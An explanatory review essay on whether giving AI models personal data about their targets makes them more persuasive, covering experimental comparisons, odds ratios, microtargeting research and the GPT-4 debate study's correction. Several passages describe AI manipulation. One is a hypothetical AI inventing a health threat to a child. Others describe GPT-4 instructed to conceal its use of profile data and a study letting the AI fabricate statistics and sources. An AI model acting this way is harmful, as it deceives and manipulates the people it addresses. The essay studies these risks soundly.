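# Does Knowing the Target Make AI More Persuasive?

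## The claim and how an experiment can test it

Personalized persuasion means fitting a message to the person who will receive it. Advertisers and political campaigns have long used a coarse version called microtargeting, in which they sort people by age, party or personality and send each group the message they expect to persuade it. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write a new message for every recipient, or hold a different conversation with each, at almost no cost. Many people therefore fear that AI will become far more persuasive once it has information about the people it addresses.

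The claim is that an AI persuades better when it knows its target than when it doesn't. This knowledge can be quite shallow. Typically, a researcher has pasted a few facts about the person into the model's instructions and asked it to use them.

The claim matters beyond advertising and elections because it is a premise in an argument about how to build AI. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) called for more work on advanced AI without human models, meaning anything in a system that represents people and lets it predict what they think or do. One reason they gave was that a good psychological model of humans would make manipulating them much easier.

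### Persuasion, manipulation and kinds of knowledge

Persuasion is changing someone's belief, attitude or action through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is the unfair kind, which works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of the field, also treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion, while other writers use "persuasion" only for honest influence. Jones and Bergen add that there may be no clear line between the two, and give the example of a case built from true but carefully selected facts.

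An AI can use the same knowledge about a person to persuade her honestly or to manipulate her. Suppose an AI is arguing for a higher fuel tax and learns that the woman it is talking to has a son with asthma. It can show her the evidence on exhaust fumes and children's lungs. It can also tell her, with no basis, that her son will end up in the hospital if the tax fails. A ten-point rise in her support for the tax would look the same in either case. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, therefore measures two things separately. It records whether people changed their minds, and calls this persuasive rather than manipulative efficacy because honest arguments may have contributed. It also counts how often the model's replies contain cues such as appeals to guilt, false promises or invented urgency. An experiment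 that records only whether people changed their minds tests persuasion and can't by itself show manipulation.

An AI might know several kinds of things about a commuter who opposes the same tax. It might have demographic facts, such as that he is 58, lives in the country and votes conservative. It might have his personality scores, usually on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). If he has never filled in a questionnaire, software can guess at his traits from what he leaves behind online. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) lists Facebook likes, Reddit posts and credit card spending as sources for such guesses. Or he might have stated his reasons: he drives forty miles to work and there is no bus.

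An assistant can also collect information about users while they talk to it. Jones and Bergen point out that a language model can ask its user questions and store the answers. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a virtual-reality headset measured the wearer's heart rate and pupil size during each exchange and passed the readings to the chatbot.

These kinds of knowledge differ enough that a result for one is only weak evidence about another. The man's age narrows down his views on fuel taxes a little, while the missing bus is his actual objection, and an argument can answer it. His heartbeat is no guide to his opinions, but unlike his age and party, it changes from one minute to the next.

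### Three comparisons

Experimenters give some people a message or conversation from an AI that has information about them (a profile), and give other people a comparison treatment. They assign people at random so that the groups are otherwise alike. The comparison treatment almost entirely determines what a study can show about the claim. Studies have used a human persuader, the same AI with no profile, and the same AI with the wrong profile.

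Salvi and colleagues held short online debates in which each participant faced either another person or GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Comparing GPT-4 with this information to a human without it varies both the debater and the information. Jones and Bergen list several reasons why a language model might out-argue a person even without a profile of the target: its training text is full of rhetoric, it has absorbed far more obscure facts than anyone could, and it faces no social consequences for defending a weak position. A win over humans is relevant to whether AI will replace human campaigners, but it does not isolate the effect of knowing the target.

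This mistake is easy to make, and it has appeared in print. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) justifies its use of personalization with a figure from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the published version of the debate study. It describes the figure as the gain over a persuader without personal data, but the figure is the gap between GPT-4 with personal data and human debaters.

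A subtler version of the same error is to credit the profile because only the personalized AI reliably beats humans, without comparing the two AI conditions directly. Suppose personalized AI beats humans by 6 points, give or take 5, and generic AI beats them by 4 points, give or take 5. Only the first lead is statistically reliable, but the two AI conditions are just 2 points apart, which is well within the noise.

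That direct comparison sets personalized AI against a generic message, meaning a persuasive message the same AI wrote without a profile. It matches the claim as stated, and most of the later argument depends on it. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) fed participants' answers about themselves into GPT-4's prompt while they waited, so each person in the targeted group read a message written for someone with those attributes. Others read a message GPT-4 wrote without targeting anyone.

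The two conditions can still differ by more than the profile. A model usually needs an instruction to use a profile, and the generic condition usually lacks both the profile and the instruction. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, switching off the sensing removed the heart-rate and pupil data along with the instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. If the two versions of the chatbot perform differently, the data may be responsible, or the model may write differently when it is asked to think about its listener. An experiment can separate these effects by testing one group with the instruction but no data and another with the data but no instruction. Wei and colleagues did this in a preliminary test of how the replies read, but not in the persuasion experiment itself.

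If the generic message does just as well, that result also has several possible explanations. Knowledge of the target may be useless, or people may respond so similarly to the same arguments that even a rich profile gives the model little to work with. The model may also have had the wrong kind of knowledge, or had useful knowledge and tailored its message badly. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), a response to two critics of their study, Hackenburg and Margetts accept weak tailoring as a possible explanation but defend demographic data as the kind that real campaigns have and use. They had also included a partial check, asking recipients whether the message would best persuade someone similar to them or someone different.

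A "generic" AI has no profile of the person, but it has learned a great deal about people in general from its training text. In a conversation it also reads the person's replies, so a commuter who mentions the missing bus has told it his reasons. In that setting, the comparison tests the value of having extra information at the start.

Finally, researchers can have the AI tailor every message under the same instructions and vary only whether the profile it uses is the reader's own or someone else's. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) did this with charity appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*. They sorted readers into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, and for the mismatched appeal they used one written for the opposite group. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. The same readers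 also saw generic appeals and appeals by human writers, so this one design contains all three comparisons.

A correct profile can beat a mismatched one only because the wrong profile makes the message less persuasive. Suppose a generic message moves people by 5 points, a correctly tailored one also by 5, and a mismatched one by 2. The correct profile then beats the wrong one by 3 points but adds nothing over the generic message. The opposite-corner method makes this more likely, because a message written for someone's opposite may irritate them where one written for a random stranger would not. The mismatched condition is therefore most informative when the experiment also includes a generic one.

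### Measuring whether anyone moved

Most studies ask people how far they agree with a statement before and after the message, on a scale of 1 to 5, 1 to 7 or 0 to 100. Many add a control group that gets no persuasive message, because answers drift a little even without one. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports that nearly all experiments ask the second time immediately after the message and few contact people again weeks later, so they usually measure short-term change.

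Researchers can average these shifts or count people who crossed some line. Akbulut and colleagues count a "flip" when someone who starts on the far side of 50 ends up on the AI's side. This rule counts a move from 48 to 52 but not the much larger move from 5 to 45. Salvi and colleagues first reverse ratings where necessary, so that a higher score always means closer to the opponent's position. On their five-point scale, a participant who argued in favor of the motion and rates it *A* gets the score 6 − *A*. They then use a statistical model to estimate how much each condition raises the odds of finishing above any given point on the scale, taking the starting score into account.

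Outside the laboratory, there may be no questionnaire to measure persuasion. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and publicly award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their view. The share of comments that earn a delta is a natural measure of success, but awarding one is voluntary. Some people change their minds and say nothing, others may award a delta partly out of courtesy, and a delta does not show how large the change was.

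People are less willing to give away money than to say they agree. Caffier and colleagues gave each participant a ten-cent bonus to keep or divide among six charities, each with its own appeal. Akbulut and colleagues asked people to give up part of a bonus of about three dollars, and also whether they would sign a petition. The sums are small, and because the six charities in Caffier's study shared one budget, the amounts given partly reflect how the appeals compare with one another.

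The weakest common measure asks people how persuasive they found the message. A reader can admire an argument and stay exactly where she was. Wei and colleagues record both things for this reason, a rating of persuasiveness and any movement toward the chatbot's position. In defense of ratings, Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled earlier studies and reported that people who rate a message as more effective also tend to hold attitudes more favorable to it. That is a fact about people, however, and choosing between a tailored and a generic message requires a fact about messages. A toy example shows the gap:

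| Message | Reader | Rating (1–7) | Shift in attitude (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | Ann | 6 | 5 |
| Tailored | Ben | 4 | 3 |
| Generic | Cara | 5 | 6 |
| Generic | Dev | 3 | 4 |

Within each message, the reader who gave the higher rating also shifted more, and the correlation across all four readers is positive (0.6). Yet the tailored message has the higher average rating (5 against 4), while the generic one produced the larger average shift (5 points against 4). This mismatch is a concern for personalization, because a message that mentions things a reader cares about may well please her more than it persuades her.

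### Reading the numbers

A percentage-point effect is the average shift on a 0 to 100 attitude scale compared with a control group. If support for the fuel tax averages 50 in the control group and 56 among people who read a generic message, the message has an effect of 6 percentage points. If a personalized message brings the average to 57, its effect is 7 points, so personalization adds 1 point. Because these effects are averages, a 6-point effect could mean that everyone moved by 6 points, or that one person in ten moved by 60 and the rest didn't move.

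An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. The odds are the probability that the outcome happens divided by the probability that it does not, or *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose 40 out of 100 people who read the generic message move toward supporting the tax, and 50 out of 100 people who read the personalized message do. The odds are 40/60, or about 0.67, for the generic message and 50/50, or 1, for the personalized one. Dividing the personalized odds by the generic odds gives an odds ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

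Papers often express an odds ratio of 1.5 as "50% higher odds", which is easy to misread as 50% more people moving. Here the number who moved rose by a quarter, from 40 to 50. If we repeatedly drew one person at random from each group and kept only the pairs in which exactly one of the two moved, the one who moved would have read the personalized message in 60% of those pairs.

The same odds ratio can also mean very different numbers of people persuaded. If only 2 in 100 readers of the generic message had been persuaded, an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise that to about 3 in 100, a gain of one person instead of ten.

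## When knowing the audience can help at all

Knowing the audience helps a campaign only when different messages work best on different people. Suppose a campaign for a fuel tax has two leaflets, one about children's lungs and one about road repairs. If the lungs leaflet works better on parents, pensioners, drivers and cyclists alike, the campaign should print that one for everybody, and it gains nothing by knowing who will read it.

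### The gain over the best single message

The gain from targeting is a difference between two averages:

$$\text{gain} = E\big[\max_m t_m(X)\big] - \max_m E\big[t_m(X)\big]$$

Here *m* is a message the campaign could send, *X* is a recipient's profile, and $t_m(X)$ is the average effect of message *m* on people with that profile. *E* is the average over all recipients, and $\max_m$ is the highest value across messages. The first term is the average effect when each recipient gets the best message for their profile. The second is the average effect when everyone gets the one message that works best on average.

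Suppose half the recipients are parents. The lungs leaflet moves parents by 6 points and everyone else by 2, while the roads leaflet does the reverse. Either leaflet alone averages 4 points. Sending each group its better leaflet averages 6, so targeting gains 2 points. Now suppose the lungs leaflet moves parents by 5 points and everyone else by 4, and the roads leaflet again does the reverse. Either leaflet alone averages 4.5 points and targeting averages 5, so the gain is only half a point.

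Effect heterogeneity is the extent to which the same message moves different people by different amounts. Targeting can't help without it, but *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) shows that it isn't enough. Suppose the lungs leaflet moves parents by 8 points and others by 3, while the roads leaflet moves parents by 2 and others by 1. Parents and non-parents differ a great deal, but the lungs leaflet is best for both, so targeting gains nothing. Targeting helps only when there is a crossover, meaning that different messages work best for different people.

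In their model for two messages, the gain depends on how much people's responses to the same message vary, how closely a person's response to one message tracks their response to the other, and how far apart the two messages are on average. If the messages are equally good on average and responses follow a bell curve, the gain is roughly 0.56 × σ × √(1 − ρ), where σ is the standard deviation of responses (their typical spread) and ρ is the correlation between a person's responses to the two messages. With a spread of 10 points and no correlation, perfect targeting gains 5.6 points. With a correlation of 0.9, it gains 1.8, because people who respond well to one message mostly respond well to the other too. If one message is also 5 points better on average, the gain drops to 0.3.

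Those figures assume that the campaign knows exactly how each person would respond, but real profiles contain errors. Suppose the campaign's data put each leaflet recipient in the correct group with probability *q*. The average effect of targeting is then 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) in the first example and 5*q* + 4(1 − *q*) in the second.

| Recipients in the correct group | First example: effect (gain) | Second example: effect (gain) |
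|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 (2) | 5 (0.5) |
| 75% | 5 (1) | 4.75 (0.25) |
| 60% | 4.4 (0.4) | 4.6 (0.1) |
| 50% | 4 (0) | 4.5 (0) |

If a campaign judges recipients' positions correctly only 50% of the time, targeting works no better than choosing each person's leaflet by coin toss. Below 50%, it does worse than sending everyone the same leaflet. *Targeted Issue Messages and Voting Behavior* makes the same point about real campaigns, which can misjudge voters' positions. Losses among the voters they misjudge can offset gains among those they judge correctly.

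But better data can matter a lot. Shchetkina and Berman reanalyzed two large experiments in which American patients and pharmacy customers received texts encouraging them to get a flu shot. Among Walmart customers, the best single text produced a vaccination rate of 31.2%, and the best of five targeting methods raised it to 32.4%, a relative gain of 4%. Among patients of two health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger, the best targeting method raised the rate from 31.5% to 37.3%, a relative gain of 18%. The second estimate is rough, because both rates have standard errors above one percentage point and the other four methods gained between 3% and 11%.

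The health systems' records included facts that Walmart's lacked, such as smoking, weight and previous flu shots. When Shchetkina and Berman restricted the analysis to facts available in both experiments, the variation they could predict among the health systems' patients fell by two thirds, almost to the level in the Walmart experiment. Most of the advantage thus seems to have come from having more relevant information, such as past flu shots, which are much more directly related to the decision to get a flu shot than age is.

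### What political campaigns could gain before chatbots

Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) ran the closest political test of the formula in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. According to MIT News, they first showed more than 23,000 people video ads about either an immigration bill or universal basic income, and trained a machine-learning model on the results. They then divided over 5,000 new participants among a control group and three groups that saw either the ad with the best average result, a random ad, or the ad the model picked for each person.

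Targeting on a single attribute, such as party affiliation, beat the best single ad by about 70%. Adding more attributes, up to four, did not increase the advantage. The advantage differed substantially between the two policies. On immigration, the targeted ads were over twice as persuasive as the best single ad, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

The result was different in the other setting, where the campaign could choose which issue to raise with each person. Tappin and colleagues, in a passage that Gilbert + Tobin quotes, found no evidence that this worked better than sending everyone "a single, high-quality (pretested) ad". Targeting did clearly beat sending ads that nobody had pretested, but a campaign can get that advantage by testing its ads, without collecting any data on the individuals it later addresses.

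Older evidence suggests that partisan groups respond to political ads in much the same way. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. Each week, some participants saw campaign ads and others saw a car insurance ad. On average, the campaign ads moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale (a little over 1 point on a 0 to 100 scale) and vote intention by 0.7 percentage points. Democrats, Republicans and independents moved by similarly small amounts. The clearest sign that matching ads to their audience helped was that Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic ads than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans did not respond more to pro-Republican ads.

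Coppock and colleagues also explain why the research literature might exaggerate differences between audiences. If journals had published only the study's statistically significant results on candidate favorability, readers would have seen four findings, one strongly positive and three negative. Theorists could then have attributed the contrast to features of the ads or the viewers, even though sampling noise was enough to produce it.

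Audiences may still differ in how they respond to ads. Coppock and colleagues divided people by party and by whether they lived in a battleground state, but did not measure moral values or personality, the trait that earlier psychological targeting on Facebook had tried to match. They estimated the spread in effects across ads and groups at about 4 points on a 0 to 100 scale, which is small in political terms but three times the average effect. Some of that spread reflects differences between ads, which pretesting can exploit, but targeting could still produce a large *relative* gain.

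The two studies are therefore easier to reconcile than they look. If an ad moves people by 1 point and targeting makes it 70% more effective, targeting adds 0.7 points. The largest study of political conversations with AI, carried out in Britain, later found that using personal data added less than half a point.

In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) found a larger effect in one group. Shortly before the 2020 US election, he showed people one of five real anti-Biden ads, chosen first at random and then by a model's prediction of which ad would hurt Biden most. Among the 586 unaligned participants who had not yet voted, targeting raised the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 percentage points. It had almost no effect among partisans, and the average effect across all participants was indistinguishable from zero.

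The study compared targeted ads with a random ad, which is easier to outperform than the best single ad because targeting can help simply by showing the strong ads more often. Jacobs-Harukawa separated this effect from the benefit of matching ads to people, and attributed 98% of the gain among those unaligned voters to matching. But he had chosen five ads for visibly different audiences, none likely to outperform all the others, which made it more likely that different ads would work best for different people. He also recruited the targeted group after the untargeted one instead of randomizing between them. The results suggest that some voters are worth targeting, but they don't provide a good estimate of the usual gain.

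Other experiments had mixed results. *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (2021) reanalyzed ads aimed at Republicans and found that they strengthened belief in climate change in some demographic groups and weakened it in others. In *Optimal multi-action treatment allocation* (2023), a field experiment on encouraging immigrants to apply for citizenship, a trained targeting rule did slightly better than the best of three treatments, but the difference was not statistically significant.

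*What's at stake in political messaging?* (Hewitt, 2022) suggests one reason why the best single message is hard to beat. Across many experiments, Hewitt found that one message could be many times more effective than another with the same goal, while the subgroup differences that theory predicts were unreliable. A message that is far ahead on average will probably also be the best choice for most individuals.

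### When the AI writes a new message

In all the political ad experiments above, the campaign chose from a stock of finished ads. Jacobs-Harukawa calls this targeting and distinguishes it from tailoring, which means creating a message to appeal to its audience. A language model usually tailors. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, GPT-4 received up to ten attributes of each participant and wrote new, untested messages.

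The formula fits this situation badly. It assumes a fixed list of messages with known effects, whereas a model can write an almost unlimited number of messages and has measured the effect of none of them. Nobody can calculate the best message for each profile, or the best one for everyone. What an experiment can measure is how well the model's actual attempts turn out:

$$E\big[t_{w(X)}(X)\big] - E\big[t_g(X)\big]$$

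Here *w*(*X*) is the message the model writes after seeing profile *X*, and *g* is its generic message. This formula can give a negative result, whereas the first cannot, because a campaign that knows every effect can always fall back on the best single message. The result also depends on how good *g* is. If *g* is weak, personalization looks valuable even if a better generic message would have worked just as well.

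An unlimited supply of messages could make personalization more powerful than the older experiments suggest. No campaign would print a national leaflet about one village's missing bus, but that might be the best argument for a man who lives there. The model's lack of test results, however, makes personalization less effective. Tappin's targeting system had learned from thousands of viewers' responses, while a model with only a profile has to guess what will persuade that sort of person. Hewitt found that none of the many theories he tested could reliably identify the strong messages.

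In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) used British survey data to predict which parts of a climate message each person would like, such as a particular opening or a transport policy. They assembled individual messages from those parts, which allowed thousands of combinations, and also combined the most popular parts into one message for everyone. The shared message raised support for net-zero policies from 42% in the control group to 52%. Overall, it beat the individual messages, which did better only among people who already favored climate action.

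### How a profile could help or hurt

Most simply, a profile could help by making the message relevant. An AI that knows a woman has an asthmatic son can discuss exhaust fumes instead of road repairs. It might also choose a style of argument that suits her. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models adapt their persuasion to the other party, describes a conversation with someone who mentions being a lab tech. The model infers that the lab tech thinks scientifically, so it separates metaphor from reality in the disputed claim, and the lab tech then agrees.

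A profile could also reveal a person's values. The AI could defend the fuel tax to a conservative as a way to reduce dependence on foreign oil, and to an environmentalist as a way to cut emissions. Political psychologists call this moral reframing. It is a natural strategy for a language model with a few political facts about its reader, but Hewitt found mixed results for it across issues.

Knowing someone's objection may be more useful, because the AI can answer it. In another *Ψ-Bench* conversation, the model's partner complains that protest "blocks traffic and bothers my friends". The model shifts from abstract principles to practical effects, such as how protest can make it normal to voice certain demands, and the partner reconsiders. These conversations are selected successes, so they can't show how often the approach works. The partner also raised the objection during the conversation,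 so the model didn't need a profile to answer it.

The same facts can lead the AI to a stereotype. Rural conservatives may oppose fuel taxes on average, but one of them may cycle to work and worry about air quality. Iyengar, Park and Sisodia (2026), in *Customer Prototypicality and the Effectiveness of Segment-Level Personalization*, note that customers within the same marketing segment still differ in important ways in how they respond. A message fitted to the typical member can fail to persuade the others. A language model may also be wrong about the typical member. In a University of Oxford (2024) statement on his study with Margetts, Hackenburg said that even leading models could not always reproduce the spread of opinion within narrow demographic groups.

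A plainly wrong guess about the audience can be worse than no guess. Caffier and colleagues found that charity appeals written for the wrong kind of reader did worse than generic ones. They suggest that people who sense a message is meant for someone else find it less relevant than a neutral appeal. Similarly, Sorace and colleagues found that messages people were likely to dislike reduced support by more than well-matched messages increased it.

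This raises the accuracy a campaign needs to break even. In the first leaflet example, a correct guess gained 2 points over the single leaflet and a wrong guess lost 2, so the campaign broke even when half its guesses were correct. If a wrong guess instead lost 4 points, two thirds of its guesses would have to be correct.

Finally, people may resent being profiled. Hackenburg and Margetts anticipated this and instructed GPT-4 not to make the tailoring obvious. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) added pop-up warnings to political ads matched to the reader's personality. Even with the warning, the targeted ads were more persuasive than non-targeted ones. Knowing about the targeting evidently doesn't make people reject a message outright, although an ad that suits an extravert is much less intrusive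 than a chatbot that brings up a child's asthma unprompted.

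## Demographic facts in a live debate

Papers on AI persuasion often cite the debate experiment in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025. In the experiment, 900 people in the United States debated either a human or GPT-4, and some opponents received six demographic facts about the participant. People who faced GPT-4 with those facts had 81.2% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's position than people who faced a human without them. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the facts, because it also changes the opponent from a human to an AI. GPT-4 with the facts did not beat GPT-4 without them by a statistically significant margin, and the researchers corrected the paper in September 2026 to say so.

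### How the debates worked

Salvi and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants gave the six facts, including age, employment status and political affiliation, in a short survey. Software then randomly assigned each participant an opponent, a topic and a side.

Participants had one minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, before they knew which side they would argue. They then had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to answer their opponent's opening and three to write a conclusion. Afterwards they rated the proposition again and guessed whether they had debated a person or an AI.

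The researchers started with 60 topics that American raters had scored, dropped the most one-sided and the hardest to debate, and sorted the remaining 30 into three groups of ten by how far the raters' opinions lay from neutral. The low-strength group included whether to keep the penny in circulation, the middle group included animal research, and the high-strength group included school uniforms. Combining two kinds of opponent, two levels of information and three groups of topics gave 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each. GPT-4 therefore held 150 debates with the six facts and 150 without.

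In every debate, GPT-4 received the topic, its side and a limit of one or two sentences per stage. In the personalized debates it also received the six facts, with political orientation marked "important!", and an instruction to "astutely use this information to craft arguments" that would persuade this opponent. It was not allowed to mention the facts or reveal that it had them. For example, when arguing for school uniforms against an unemployed opponent, it could bring up the cost of clothes but could not say why it had chosen that point.

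### Results against human opponents

The baseline in the published results is debates between two people without personal information. The 95% confidence interval in the table is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. *P* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of opponent were equally persuasive.

| Opponent | Odds of higher agreement, relative to a human without the facts | 95% confidence interval | *P* |
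|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the six facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with the six facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

Only GPT-4 with the demographic facts clearly beat the baseline. In a simpler analysis, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports a lead of 0.36 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

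Much of that lead came from people moving away from their human opponents. In the 2024 preprint, Salvi and colleagues reported that participants who debated an uninformed human moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's side, while those who debated the informed GPT-4 moved an average of 0.14 points toward it. The researchers suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves, because everyone had to write arguments for their own side before reading the other one. The standard error on the 0.14-point shift is about 0.1, so even the most successful opponent may have produced no net movement toward its side. The study had no group that skipped the debate, so we can't tell how far opinions would have drifted without one.

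The near tie between humans and GPT-4 without the demographic facts is typical of models from that period. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The AI's average lead was 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Results varied a lot between studies, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in early 2025. Only the debate study used personalization, so the pooled figure doesn't show whether a profile helps.

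### What the six facts added

To isolate the value of the facts, one can divide the two GPT-4 results by each other. Both are odds relative to the same human baseline, so the baseline cancels out:

$$\frac{1.812}{1.219} \approx 1.49$$

GPT-4 with the facts therefore had about 49% higher odds of moving people toward its side than GPT-4 without them. The original paper's *P* value for this difference was 0.04, and its conclusion was that personalized GPT-4 "strongly outperforms" the generic version.

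That *P* value came from a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reran the analysis with the correct reference group and got the same 48.7% advantage, but with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a *P* value of 0.07. They withdrew the claim that personalized GPT-4 outperforms the generic version. They now say the comparison can't establish a benefit from personalization, probably because each condition had too few participants.

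The change from 0.04 to 0.07 makes little difference to the strength of the evidence. The interval matters more because it is wide, running from a slight disadvantage to more than double the odds. If we pair each person from one GPT-4 condition with someone from the other and leave out ties, the more persuaded person would have faced the informed GPT-4 about 60% of the time, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 69%. Judging by the interval's width, the facts would have to raise the odds by about 84% for an experiment of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. It could easily miss a useful effect, and its result is also compatible with the much smaller gain in the later British study.

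The two versions of GPT-4 also had different instructions. In the prompts that Salvi and colleagues printed, only the personalized version was told to persuade its opponent. The researchers also told the human debaters to be as persuasive as possible. The generic version was told to write an opening, answer the opponent's main points and close the debate. Even if the 49% is real, some of it may come from the instruction to persuade rather than from the demographic facts.

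Salvi and colleagues still maintain in the correction that GPT-4 made better use of personal information than humans did. This information raised GPT-4's odds by 49% and lowered the human debaters' by 16%, but both figures are imprecise, and a rough calculation from their confidence intervals gives a *P* value of about 0.05 for the difference. The humans also had to read the profile, think of a way to use it and write their argument within the same few minutes as everyone else.

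If the facts did help, nobody knows how. The researchers ran the debates through software that counts types of words, such as pronouns, emotional words and words associated with analytical thinking. GPT-4's texts looked much the same with and without the facts. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* hypothesizes that GPT-4 raised different issues instead of changing its style. Word counts could easily miss that, because a sentence about exhaust fumes and one about oil imports can have the same length, tone and readability. The similarity is therefore weak evidence against tailoring, but no mechanism for the 49% has been demonstrated.

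One demographic fact, party affiliation, did predict who would move. In the preprint's data, Republicans had 60% higher odds than Democrats of ending up closer to their opponent's side, after accounting for the type of opponent. A difference like this could help a campaign decide whom to talk to, but not what to say, because it doesn't show that Republicans and Democrats respond best to different arguments.

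### How later papers misread the 81.2%

Later papers have repeatedly treated the 81.2% as the benefit of personal data. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) cites the study as finding that language models were about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographics. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (October 2026) attributes an 81.2% increase in the odds to GPT-4 "given access to personal information" but doesn't state the baseline, which a reader would naturally assume is GPT-4 without that access.

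*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, also from October 2026, makes the error described earlier, and it also reports that GPT-4 with personal information had a 64.4% "success rate". The 64.4% is only the odds ratio in another form:

$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} \approx 0.644$$

When the informed GPT-4 and a human debater were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. It could reach that figure while changing very few minds, if human debaters changed even fewer.

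The misreading affected the planned sample size of the *Successive Training Stages* study, which converted the 81.2% into an expected effect of 0.33 standard deviations and calculated that it needed 731 participants. The same conversion turns the 49% into 0.22 standard deviations. Because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, detecting the smaller effect would require more than twice as many people.

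Its own experiment found personalized GPT-4 no more persuasive than neutral texts. Participants read texts on ten political issues, which the researchers had picked from the debate topics where opinions had changed most. GPT-4 tailored its texts to the same six kinds of facts plus a personal value that each reader had described. Its readers shifted by 0.055 points on average, compared with 0.056 for people who read neutral texts. The experiment had no generic GPT-4 condition, so it can't show whether tailoring helped or hurt, but it does show that giving GPT-4 a profile and a persuasive prompt doesn't guarantee persuasion.

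### Where the debate format matters

GPT-4 wrote three to six sentences per debate, which left little room to develop a tailored case, so the study may understate what a profile can do in a longer exchange. But the limit could also exaggerate the value of a profile. If GPT-4 has only two sentences, it has to pick one argument, and knowing the opponent could help it pick well. It would need that help less in a two-page text, which could include the arguments about lungs, roads and oil imports and let readers respond to whichever one matters to them.

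On the high-strength topics, where opinions were rated strongest, informed GPT-4's advantage over humans was 64.2% and not statistically significant (*P* = 0.14), whereas it was significant in the other two topic groups. But with only 50 debates per condition, the confidence interval runs from −14.7% to +216.1%, so the result doesn't show that strong opinions resist personalized AI. The grouping is also odd, with abortion and the death penalty among the low-strength topics and school uniforms among the high-strength ones. Only 20 people rated each topic, and Salvi and colleagues found that the grouping correlated very poorly with how strongly the debaters themselves felt.

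Sides were assigned at random, so many people defended positions they didn't hold, which could have made the human debaters unusually weak opponents. When the researchers kept only opponents whose assigned side matched their own opinion, informed GPT-4's lead over humans rose to 122.8%, although the interval ran from 6.2% to 367.3%. Random assignment also meant that some participants already agreed with their opponent, which left GPT-4 less room to change their minds with the facts it had.

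About three quarters of GPT-4's opponents realized they were debating an AI. People who believed this moved closer to their opponent's position than people who thought they faced a human, perhaps because conceding to a machine is less embarrassing or because they took a strong argument as a sign of AI. Adjusting for this belief reduced informed GPT-4's lead over humans only slightly, to 70.2%.

The researchers also used an old model, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and current models are far more capable. A better model might make more use of the six facts, but it might also write such a good generic argument that the facts add little. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* predicts larger effects from personality traits and moral values, or from better prompts.

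### Adding personality scores and invented statistics

Timm and colleagues tested a fuller profile in a much smaller study, with only 33 participants. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, each participant's age, gender, profession, education and main country of residence, along with Big Five scores from a ten-question test. Each participant held four debates and read two static arguments, one by a human and one by the AI. Most of the topics were less entrenched, such as lab-grown meat and space tourism. Participants defended their actual opinions, and the AI had about 200 words per reply.

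In one version of the debate, the AI had a simple prompt to change the person's mind. In another, it also had the person's profile. In a third, it was allowed to make up realistic-looking statistics and sources. The last version combined the profile with invented statistics. One copy of the model suggested how to appeal to the person, a second supplied statistics to match, and a third wrote the reply.

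| Treatment | Average shift toward the message's side (seven-point scale) | Share who moved toward it |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, simple prompt | 0.78 ± 0.46 | 42.7% |
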